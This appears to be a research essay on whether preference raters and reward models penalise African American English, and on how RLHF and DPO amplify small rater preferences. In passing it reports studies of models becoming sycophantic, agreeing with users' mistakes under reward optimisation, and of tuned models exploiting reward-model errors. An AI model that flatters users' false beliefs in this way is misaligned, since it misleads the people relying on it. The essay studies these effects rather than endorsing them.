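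OpenAI also chose its InstructGPT raters partly by how closely they agreed with its researchers on which answers were better, and this could matter more. Someone who liked informal answers more than the researchers did would have been less likely to be hired, whatever dialect they spoke. A company that selects raters this way gets consistent ratings partly because it excludes people with different tastes.

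Raters often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. A separate group that had not gone through the same screening agreed about 77 per cent of the time.

Meta's reviewers also checked the written material, including the example answers a model learns from before anyone compares its outputs. They could approve only texts free of grammatical, spelling and other writing errors, and could edit a text to improve its style. A reviewer who took habitual *be* for an error would have corrected or rejected an answer containing it. This is one reason raters may seldom see an answer in African American English (AAE).

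### What the instructions ask for

OpenAI told raters in the final evaluation of InstructGPT to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Its first example of helpfulness was "writing in clear language". Others included answering the question the user meant to ask, not rambling, and remembering that "football" does not mean American football everywhere. The excerpt of the instructions that OpenAI published has no rule about dialect or standard grammar.

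For borderline cases, raters were instructed to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They also gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Customer service has a polite, fairly formal register, and many people expect it in a standard variety. A rater could follow these instructions faithfully and still mark down an answer in AAE because it didn't sound like customer service.

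Clarity also depends on the reader. An answer in AAE may be clear to the AAE speaker who asked for it but confusing to a contractor abroad. OpenAI acknowledged more generally that the raters could misjudge what the user wanted because they had not written the prompts.

Other projects have deliberately given raters no standard to apply. Kirk and colleagues issued no guidelines on what makes an answer good, and raters in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* were told to follow their own opinion. This removes the developer's preference for a register but leaves the raters' own. When the PRISM participants wrote their own instructions for an ideal AI model, professionalism was among the most common themes, alongside factual accuracy, humanness and harmlessness. They also rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Good writing averaged in the high eighties, about the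 same as being factual or helpful.

But people don't always choose according to what they say matters to them. After each conversation, the same participants reported why they had picked their favourite model, and those reasons correlated only weakly with what they had earlier called important. A questionnaire about attitudes to dialect might predict raters' votes just as poorly.

### When raters know the dialect

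The closest evidence on how raters treat AAE comes from people paid to judge whether social media posts are offensive. Companies use these labels to train automatic filters, much as they use preferences to train reward models. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found that posts with signs of AAE were more likely to be labelled offensive in several widely used datasets. Filters trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in AAE, or by people who identified as African American, as they were to flag other tweets.

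Such a correlation could arise because the AAE tweets in the collections really were ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that kept the tweets the same and varied what online workers knew about them. Some workers saw only a tweet in AAE, while others also learned that it was probably in AAE, or that its author was probably Black. Those who had this information were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive.

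One explanation is that the workers had misread the tweets. Some words that are insults from a stranger are friendly or neutral among AAE speakers, and a reader who doesn't know who is talking will take them as insults. Another is that workers who read about race or dialect became careful not to seem prejudiced. Either explanation would fit the British research on accents, in which raising awareness of accent bias did most to narrow the gap between accents. The result is harder to reconcile with a simple version of Rosa and Flores's argument, since these workers became more lenient when they had reason to think the writer was Black.

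The first explanation matters more for chatbots. Nobody tells preference raters that an answer is in AAE, so a rater who doesn't recognise the dialect has to guess why the grammar looks odd. A rater who does recognise it might object to a language model using AAE, because the model isn't a member of any community, and in that case labelling the dialect could lower the score.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues surveyed politically and demographically varied people about their beliefs and had them rate posts for toxicity, to see whose judgments were harshest. Conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. General strictness would not explain this pattern, because stricter raters would have rated both kinds of post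 as more toxic.

This was a correlation between raters' beliefs and their ratings, so it doesn't show that changing the beliefs would change the ratings. But it suggests that the penalty for AAE varies from rater to rater, and that a company could change the average penalty by hiring different raters. None of Meta's four tests was designed to measure such differences between raters. OpenAI looked for people who could recognise offensive language about different groups, but that is a different skill from reading a group's dialect fairly.

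Labelling a tweet as offensive is a different task from choosing between an assistant's answers. Tweets are personal and often angry, unlike an assistant's advice on housing. A worker could find an AAE answer inoffensive and still think it less suitable than the same answer in Standard American English (SAE). The essay graders in Georgia, who penalised AAE features in exam answers, are a better parallel in that respect.

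### Confident wording and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2024) found that paid workers missed many factual errors in model answers. The workers were less likely to notice these errors when the answer was assertive, even though raters should find it easier to be objective about facts than about tone. The researchers had language models produce answers that varied in how assertive and how complex they were. They asked the workers to mark different kinds of error, including factual ones, and also checked the answers themselves.

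Here wording changed people's judgment of something they could in principle have looked up. The workers apparently took confidence as a sign of accuracy, as the courtroom listeners did with the direct witness. They were not expressing a taste for confident prose, which the task hadn't asked about. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that formatting and first impressions influenced ratings in their own data.

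In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined preference datasets that developers use to tune models and found that people were biased against answers expressing uncertainty. The raters may sometimes have been right, since hedging about a simple fact makes an answer less useful. But when the model is unsure, a rater who marks down the hedge rewards unwarranted confidence.

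Both findings make it more plausible that raters will confuse how an answer sounds with whether it is right, though neither is about dialect, since people can hedge or be blunt in any variety. A rater who associates SAE with expertise could overlook a mistake in an SAE answer and check the AAE version more suspiciously. A researcher could easily adapt Hosking and colleagues' design to test this by putting the same factual error into an SAE answer and an AAE one, and counting how many raters notice it in each.

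### A taste for "nuanced" and "underscore"

Chatbots use some words much more than people do, and "delve", "intricate" and "realm" became well known as signs of AI writing. Juzek and Ward studied whether this habit comes from the people who rate model answers. Their study is unusually relevant because they imitated the rating task and recruited people from countries like those where companies hire raters.

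The researchers began by finding words that tuning appears to promote. Meta had published two versions of a small Llama model, one before and one after tuning on instructions and preferences. The researchers took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in common use, and had both versions continue each abstract from the middle. Each version wrote more than two million words. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the untuned model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the untuned one, 813 were also more common in the tuned model's text than in the human-written abstracts.

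Other things had changed between the two versions, including instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that nothing else is known to cause such overuse, but they also needed to see whether people prefer the words. They scored each word by dividing its percentage increase in use, from the untuned to the tuned model, by 1,000. "Nuanced" increased by 8,343 per cent and scored 8.3, while "underscore" scored 2.8. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

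The tuned model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward removed versions that were too long or too short, and any containing one of the 21 best-known "AI words", because many readers had by then learned to dislike "delve". From the remaining 8,710, they picked 30 pairs, each a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, and their lengths were almost the same.

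The raters were 400 people recruited online and paid about $15 an hour, 90 per cent of them in Africa and 10 per cent in Southeast Asia. Each saw 20 of the pairs, side by side in random positions, and chose the version they preferred overall. The researchers added questions to catch people who weren't reading. They excluded 187 participants, mostly for failing these checks, and kept 4,039 ratings.

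People chose the text with more of the promoted words 52.4 per cent of the time. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, according to a chi-square test. Juzek and Ward conclude that raters have a slight but systematic preference for these words.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The chi-square test treats the 4,039 choices as independent, but 213 people made about 19 each, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between texts. It gave the same preference of 52.4 per cent, which they report as highly significant, but their test compares that figure with zero instead of 50 per cent, the figure for an even split. Their published numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about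 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent, and the usual threshold for significance is about two. The preference may well be real, but the experiment doesn't establish it firmly.

The results also differ between words. When the high-scoring text contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. The pairs with "nuanced" should have shown the strongest preference for the high-scoring text, because one use of the word adds more to a text's score than the average gap between the two texts in a pair. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" does. Other features that came along with the promoted words could also have influenced people. Juzek and Ward looked for such features and saw no clear pattern, but could not rule them out.

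The study's method is its most useful part for research on dialect. All the texts were formal scientific prose in standard English, so it tested only vocabulary. A difference in grammar is far more noticeable than an extra use of the word "underscore", and raters could react to it more strongly, whether favourably or unfavourably.

### Did "delve" come from African English?

In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern, in the *Guardian*, and others suggested that chatbots use "delve" so often because the word is common in the English of the African workers who train them. If so, raters' dialect would already have changed how models write, and in the opposite direction from the prejudice this research usually looks for. The explanation works only if many raters were African, "delve" was more common in their English than elsewhere, and they preferred answers containing it.

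There is little public evidence that many raters were African. Juzek and Ward write that companies often recruit in the Global South, but that includes much of Asia and Latin America. Only one person in the InstructGPT survey was from an African country, Zimbabwe. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that OpenAI employed workers in Kenya, but they labelled harmful text to make ChatGPT less toxic rather than choosing the better of two answers. The raters of later ChatGPT versions may have come from other places, and OpenAI has not published a comparable survey of them.

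Juzek and Ward report that follow-up research, including an earlier paper of their own, has not confirmed that the overused words are more common in the raters' dialects. Nearly all of these words were already becoming more frequent before chatbots appeared. Raters also tend to be young, so their choices might reflect the vocabulary of a generation rather than a region. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia's (2026) essay on chatbots' rhetorical habits, the earlier paper found no evidence that the model's design or raw training data was responsible for the overuse, and its results were consistent with a role for human feedback but did not prove one.

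Large studies of published writing can show how far words like "delve" have spread, but not where language models got them. Boggia cites an analysis of more than fifteen million biomedical abstracts by Kobak and colleagues, who used the sudden rise of such words to estimate that language models had helped with at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024. A better test of where the models got "delve" would compare how often Nigerian, Kenyan, British and American writers used it in the same kinds of text before 2022.

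The experiment with 400 raters does not settle the claim either. Nine-tenths of the participants were in Africa, and there was no comparison group from Britain or the United States to show whether people there would have chosen differently. The researchers did not test whether a participant's own dialect predicted their choices. They had also removed the texts with the best-known AI words, including "delve". Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, location, dialect or the task is responsible for the result. People from any country might treat an impressive word as a sign of quality when they skim an unfamiliar abstract.

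Even if the claim is true, we could infer little from it about how the same raters would treat AAE. "Delve" is a formal word that fits into standard grammar. A rater in Lagos could like it because it sounds educated, and dislike *don't nobody answer the phone* because it sounds uneducated to them.

### Ratings without a settled preference

All of this assumes that ratings express preferences, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many do not. They draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people regularly answer questions on which they have no opinion. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often hardly related. Other people form an opinion only when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

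Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, about a fifth, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant three times saw a model reply to "Hello" with an offer of help, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers then sorted 44 of these inconsistent cases, in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, by likely cause. They judged that in 25 the person had no real preference, usually because the exchange was too trivial. In 14 the person could reasonably have judged the answer in more than one way. For example, a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive another. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and in one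 the person seemed to be still forming a real opinion.

Those proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and they depend on how the researchers interpreted each one. Some of the smaller differences may also come from how PRISM collected scores. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing a number, so they could easily miss their earlier position by 15 points, though this would not explain a jump from 10 to 100. Choosing between two answers side by side may be more reliable.

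Wording affected scores in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is out of 100. It included pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7 per cent of the comparisons, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a score of 100, and gave a more technical phrasing of it 0.

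Such errors would cancel out over thousands of ratings if they were random, but in PluriHarms the less consistent people also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of the requests. They could not predict who would be inconsistent from demographic traits, political views or psychological measures, so a company could not easily screen such people out. To check whether the inconsistent raters were simply not paying attention, they looked at people who had passed attention checks and found the same pattern. It is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

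Raters without settled preferences could weaken or strengthen a dialect bias. A rater who clicks at random adds noise, which makes any bias harder for a reward model to learn, although the noise cancels out over many ratings. A rater who reads both answers but has no view on which is better might pick the one that sounds more correct. Dialect would then matter most where the two answers are equally good, and even a small tendency to choose this way would not cancel out.

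Ghafouri and colleagues describe another problem that consistency checks would miss. Two people can each use the word "helpful" consistently but mean different things by it, such as informative or emotionally supportive. "Well written" is ambiguous in the same way. One rater may mean that the text is easy to follow, and another that it obeys the rules taught at school. Only the second meaning counts against African American English, but both raters would pass a consistency check.

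### Comparing one answer in two dialects

The studies of tweets measured how offensive people found African American English (AAE), while the studies of assistants' answers and abstracts varied wording only within standard English. To connect the two, researchers would need to show the same assistant answer in Standard American English and in AAE to working raters and ask which version is better. Asking AAE speakers whether they want answers in AAE answers a different question, because most of the people who rate answers are not the people who would receive them.

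Fluent AAE speakers should write or check the AAE versions, so that raters don't react to clumsy imitations. The experiment should also vary the quality of the answers, as the British study of lawyers did. If raters still choose an SAE answer when the AAE one is more accurate, their preference affects the accuracy of the answers users get as well as the style. Telling half the raters which dialect they are reading, as Sap and colleagues did, would help separate misunderstanding from dislike. Raters should be able to declare a tie, because a forced choice could make a trivial preference look strong.

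Smaller preferences take more ratings to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 60–40 preference for SAE, researchers would need about 200 independent choices. For a 52.4–47.6 preference, they would need about 3,400, and more in practice because each rater makes many choices, which are not independent of one another.

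## How does a slight preference among raters become a habit of the model?

Preference tuning pushes a language model towards whatever scores higher, even when the difference in score is small. Juzek and Ward found that raters chose texts with more of the promoted words 52.4 per cent of the time. If raters preferred one of two wordings at that rate, then by the standard formulas a fully tuned model would use it 72 per cent of the time under one plausible setting and 96 per cent under another. The calculation is idealised, and real systems may exaggerate a preference more or less than this.

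### From votes to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(*z*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Adding ten points to every score leaves these percentages unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

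The formula can also be inverted. If people choose A with probability *p*, A's lead is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A 52.4 per cent preference therefore gives a lead of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096.

Developers have to estimate the scores from votes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the usual method. They take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a question and answer into a single number. They then adjust the whole model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of error. For each vote this is:

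loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.693 whichever one the rater chose. If one answer leads by two points, the loss falls to 0.127 when the rater chose it but rises to 2.127 when the rater chose the other. A big lead therefore lowers the average loss only if raters consistently choose the leading answer.

For the 52.4 per cent preference, the average loss is lowest when the lead in score is 0.096. This lowers the loss only slightly compared with equal scores, from 0.6931 to 0.6920, but training adjusts the model for even small reductions.

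### How style gets into the score

To see how dialect could affect the score, split it into two parts:

r(answer) = content + *s* × style

Let style be 1 for an answer in SAE and 0 for one in AAE. Then *s* is the bonus for writing in SAE. When both answers are in SAE, each gets the bonus and it cancels out. The bonus affects the prediction only in a mixed pair, where one answer is in SAE and the other in AAE.

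Suppose *s* starts at zero, so the reward model predicts votes from content alone. If SAE answers win mixed pairs more often than the model predicts, raising *s* reduces the loss. Training keeps raising *s* until the predicted share of wins matches the actual share. The reward model therefore learns a style preference whenever style helps predict the ratings.

A reward model can learn to favour SAE if SAE answers win more often, whatever the reason. They might win because raters dislike AAE, or because the SAE answers in the data happen to be more accurate. In the second case, a reward model that cannot fully detect accuracy could still favour SAE even if raters judged every answer fairly.

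An ordinary reward model has no separate *s* to inspect, but researchers can alter one feature of an answer and see how the score changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features, including jargon and list-like structure. It first examined 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train several open reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, and when only one was structured, 65.5 per cent.

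The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate each feature while keeping the content, and collected new human votes on the results. On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

The models they tested preferred the structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 65.5 per cent in the human comparisons. But the percentage of wins exaggerates the strength of the models' preference, because any lead in score counts as a win. If content is equal, even a reward model that captures the raters' preference perfectly will score the structured answer higher every time.

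A few consistent votes can create a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example containing a list from a set of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred answers with lists 51 per cent of the time. When they added comparisons in which the answer with a list always won, making up 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 per cent. Raters would probably agree less about dialect, so it would take more votes to have the same effect.

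### From scores to habits

Once they have a reward model, developers adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − *k* × divergence from the reference model

The reference model is usually the fine-tuned model that developers started with. Divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. To calculate it, developers take ln(tuned probability / reference probability) for each answer and average over the answers the tuned model gives. The weight *k* sets the size of the penalty for this movement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the model can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

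This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as:

tuned probability = reference probability × exp(reward / *k*) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when we compare two answers.

If the reference model uses two wordings of the same advice equally often, and the first has a reward lead of 0.096, then the tuned model's best probability *p* of using the first wording satisfies ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0.096/*k*. With *k* at 0.1, the odds are exp(0.96), or 2.6 to 1, so the tuned model uses the first wording 72% of the time. With *k* at 0.03, the odds are almost 25 to 1, and it uses the first wording 96% of the time.

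The tuned model's odds are the raters' odds, about 1.10 to 1, raised to the power 1/*k*. At *k* = 1 the model would reproduce the raters' 52.4 per cent, and any smaller value magnifies the preference. Zhang and colleagues set *k* at 0.1 in one training method and started it at 0.01 in another. The table shows what percentage of the time the tuned model would use the preferred wording if the reference model used it 50 or 90 per cent of the time.

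| *k* | Reference model at 50 | Reference model at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.3 | 95.9 |
| 0.03 | 96.1 | 99.5 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

If a model already writes almost entirely in SAE, preference training can reduce its use of AAE only slightly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that the change in a habit shrinks towards zero as the reference model's behaviour becomes more uniform. The effect on dialect would therefore be largest where the reference model's dialect varies, perhaps when a user writes in AAE.

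Repeated rounds of tuning can compound the effect. If each round takes the last round's model as its new reference, the odds grow by the same factor every time. Three full rounds at *k* = 0.1 would take the even split to about 95 to 5. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues also found that methods that keep generating and scoring new answers produced much more bold text and many more lists than training on one fixed batch. In one of these methods, they also updated the reference model at each round.

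The best direct test of the mechanism concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each of many questions, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. In roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. When they chose from more answers, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

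Picking the highest-scoring answer in this way magnifies small leads even more directly. Suppose a model writes four answers with equally good content, each equally likely to be in SAE or AAE. At least one will be in SAE 94 per cent of the time, and an SAE answer will then be picked whether SAE's lead in score is 0.096 or 10.

### Why real models depart from the formula

The value of *k* means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score while leaving *k* at 0.1 has the same effect as halving *k* to 0.05. The worked example assumes that the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, so we can't tell how much a company's model exaggerates its raters' preferences from the *k* in its training report alone.

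The solution also describes a model at the end of perfect training. Real training usually stops earlier, which leaves the habit weaker than the formula predicts. But imperfect training doesn't always weaken a habit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 analysis of tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, finds that when a language model cannot represent the ideal solution, a small *k* tends to drive it towards a few repeated answers.

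The reward model may miss a lead as small as 0.096. With 100 independent votes on otherwise equal pairs, the estimated lead would typically be wrong by about 0.2, twice the true lead. More votes reduce this error, but reward models trained on the same votes can still differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten versions of a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and the gaps between accepted and rejected answers varied substantially from one version to another.

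Real answers differ in content as well as wording. An AAE answer whose content is worth 0.2 points more would beat the SAE answer, despite SAE's style bonus of 0.096. But this gives AAE limited protection, because the language model can usually put the better content into SAE and earn both rewards. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about formatting, which a model can change more easily than the quality of its answer.

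### The same arithmetic without a reward model

Direct preference optimization uses the same mathematics. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that the reward becomes *k* × ln(tuned probability / reference probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a question. They then substituted this into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore adjust the language model's probabilities directly to fit the raters' votes.

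In the example, the tuned model fits a 52.4 per cent preference when *k* times the change in its log-odds equals 0.096. At *k* = 0.1, the log-odds must change by 0.96, which again turns an even split into 72 to 28. Researchers can recover the implied score of any answer by comparing its probability before and after tuning. Mire and colleagues used this method to include such models in their study of reward models.

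### Pooling raters who disagree

Now suppose the raters fall into two groups, with 80 per cent choosing the standard wording 60 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent choosing it only 30 per cent of the time. The pooled figure is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30, or 54 per cent. A single reward model trained on everyone's votes gives the standard wording a lead of 0.16, and at *k* = 0.1 an even split becomes 83 to 17. A model tuned only on the smaller group's votes would use the non-standard wording more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

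The numbers are invented, but they show how a single reward model can favour the majority's choice even when the minority's preference is stronger. With these preferences, the result would reverse only if the minority made up more than a third of the raters. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 54 per cent more precise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) developed the general theory in *Distributional Preference Learning*. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the rating. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which in their version scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out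 that this rule can fail to rank first an answer that would beat every other one head to head.

Votes also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, most users of a college advice chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US scheme for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grants, which saves the majority a little time but could keep a poorer student out of college. The researchers prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot reveal which answer benefits people most on average.

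They also looked at pooling in real data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer higher about half the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained on the harmlessness votes and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

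A reward model's input includes the question as well as the answer, so it may contain some information about the rater's dialect. If raters who like AAE answers also write their questions in AAE, the model could learn to favour AAE for those questions only. But if everyone rates answers to the same SAE questions, the model can't distinguish the groups.

### When raters never see the dialect

All of these calculations need votes on mixed pairs, with one answer in SAE and one in AAE. If every pair contains two SAE answers, the bonus *s* always cancels and the loss is the same whether *s* is 5, 0 or −5, so the votes contain no information about AAE. Shapira and colleagues prove the equivalent for sycophancy, where only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups.

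The reward model still scores an AAE answer, but it has to extrapolate from what it learned about other answers and from the language model it was built on. If raters marked down spelling mistakes, the reward model may treat *don't nobody answer* as another mistake. If they rewarded a friendly tone, it may treat AAE as friendly. A low score in this situation is not direct evidence that the raters were prejudiced.

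Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that such scores can be unpredictable. After the researchers removed every example containing bold text, the reward model still scored the bold answer higher in 57.5 per cent of 200 test pairs. The figure for lists was 51 per cent. The result for bold is about two standard errors above an even split, so the preference may be weaker than it looks.

A developer could easily overlook an extrapolated score for AAE. Mire and colleagues found few AAE features in RewardBench, a common test of reward models, so a model could do well on it whatever score it gives AAE. The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't solve this. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the tuned model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. But if the reference model answers an AAE speaker in AAE, the reward model may never have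 learned from a vote on such an answer.

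## Do reward models score non-standard varieties lower?

In the main published test, all 17 reward models scored answers lower after software had converted them from Standard American English (SAE) to African American English (AAE). When people had written the AAE, six of the models favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear difference. A 2026 test of ten newer models found mostly small gaps in both directions. The tests differ in who wrote the AAE and in whether it appeared in the question or the answer, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

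### Turning a benchmark into AAE

Mire and colleagues started with RewardBench, in which each item has a question, a better answer and a worse one. People chose the better answer in some items, and in others it came from a stronger language model. The researchers removed items containing computer code, because changing a keyword could break a program, and kept 1,843 of the 2,985 items.

They then converted every question and answer into AAE in two steps. The first used ten grammar rules from an earlier project by Ziems and colleagues. In that project, three AAE speakers had checked more than 2,500 converted sentences and accepted at least 91.4 per cent of each rule's changes. The second step used ten spelling rules that imitate pronunciation, such as changing *with* to *wiff*. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated social media posts converted by these rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping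 the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Most pairs consisted of a tweet in AAE and its human translation into SAE, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. None of these texts answered a question, so the reward models received a blank in place of the question.

Twelve of the 17 systems were ordinary reward models, and the other five were chatbots tuned by direct preference optimization.

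### Telling a better answer from a worse one

In the first experiment, the question and both answers were in the same dialect, and the researchers counted how often each model scored the better answer higher. The models were right 70 to 89 per cent of the time in SAE. All 17 did worse in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The average drop was 4 points, or roughly 70 extra mistakes on the 1,843 items. For 12 of the models, the drop was statistically significant.

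Some of the mistakes concerned safety. When the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a polite refusal above the answer "1234". After the rules changed the question to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and converted the refusal to AAE, the same model scored "1234" higher. For a question about how to "kill the lights in my room", the rules converted only the answers, and a second model then scored a refusal to help with "killing lights" above the correct advice about the light switch.

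A drop in accuracy is different from a penalty for AAE. When both answers are in AAE, a fixed penalty lowers both scores equally and doesn't change which answer scores higher. The drop means that the models were worse at judging content once the wording had changed.

Other changes of wording can lower a reward model's accuracy just as much. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. When a language model paraphrased the items, a reward model trained in the usual way lost 5 to 12 points of accuracy, depending on the type of question. The other changes, which included typos and stray punctuation, lowered its accuracy by 9 to 22 points on average.

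These figures come from a different reward model, so they are only a rough guide to what is normal. But they show that a 4-point drop could come from a general weakness with unfamiliar wording rather than a particular problem with AAE, though AAE speakers would get worse judgments in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, Mire and colleagues would have had to run the same 17 models on paraphrased or misspelled SAE.

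### The same answer in both dialects

The second experiment compared scores for the same text in SAE and AAE. Mire and colleagues report the gap as an effect size (Cohen's *d*) so that models with different scoring scales can be compared. A positive number means SAE scored higher.

All 17 models favoured SAE on the benchmark answers, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. The average was 0.68, which is medium to large by the usual convention. On the human-written pairs, effect sizes ranged from −0.65 to 0.34.

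The size of this gap poorly predicted how much accuracy a model lost in the first experiment. RM-Mistral-7B had the largest gap on the benchmark answers but lost only 2 points of accuracy, which was not significant. BTRM had a gap less than half as large and lost 7 points. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a strong preference for SAE.

Mire and colleagues also used software that estimates how closely a text resembles the tweets of AAE speakers. Among the human-written texts, nine models gave lower scores to more AAE-like texts and eight gave them higher scores. The texts covered different subjects, so the score differences may have little to do with dialect.

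### When the question is in AAE

A reward model could favour SAE answers to SAE questions and AAE answers to AAE questions. The third experiment tested this with the converted benchmark by scoring the same answer in AAE and in SAE for each AAE question.

When the question was in African American English (AAE), all 17 reward models scored the answer in Standard American English (SAE) higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. They also favoured SAE answers when the question was in SAE, with effect sizes from 0.39 to 0.96. The averages were 0.57 for AAE questions and 0.62 for SAE questions, so the dialect of the question made little difference. Preference tuning with these scores would encourage a chatbot to answer AAE speakers in SAE, though some of them may want that.

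### Problems with rule-made dialect

The strongest evidence against the reward models depends on answers converted to AAE by rules, and some of these are poor imitations. *Each other* became *eat otha*, and *person* became *pussen*. A reward model that penalises spelling mistakes would probably penalise these too. The researchers applied the grammar and spelling rules together, so their results do not show how much of the penalty was due to grammar.

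Some conversions also changed the meaning. A refusal that began "I cannot fulfill that request" became "I cannot fulfill no request", which in AAE means the chatbot will not fulfil any request. For the problem "Divide 45 by 9", the rules removed *is* from the correct answer and produced "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." One reward model scored the wrong answer, "22.5", higher. Many people would also have trouble reading "9 5" as "9 is 5".

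Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer stayed better after conversion. They thought this was reasonable after looking at some examples, but acknowledged that the conversion rules can introduce errors. These errors could account for part of the 4-point drop in accuracy.

Even correct conversions may not resemble what people write. The software used to estimate how AAE-like a text is, on a scale from 0 to 1, scored the better answers 0.06 on average before conversion and 0.10 after it. Human-written AAE averaged 0.39, and even its SAE translations averaged 0.19. The software was trained on tweets, so its scores probably reflect casual vocabulary and everyday subjects as well as dialect. The converted answers kept a chatbot's formal vocabulary and subject matter, which few people would combine with so many respellings.

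Rule-made text is still useful because researchers can convert thousands of answers cheaply and know exactly which features they changed. They could also apply one rule at a time to see whether a reward model reacts to habitual *be*, to negative concord or only to the spelling. But a penalty measured this way may differ from the penalty for AAE as people write it.

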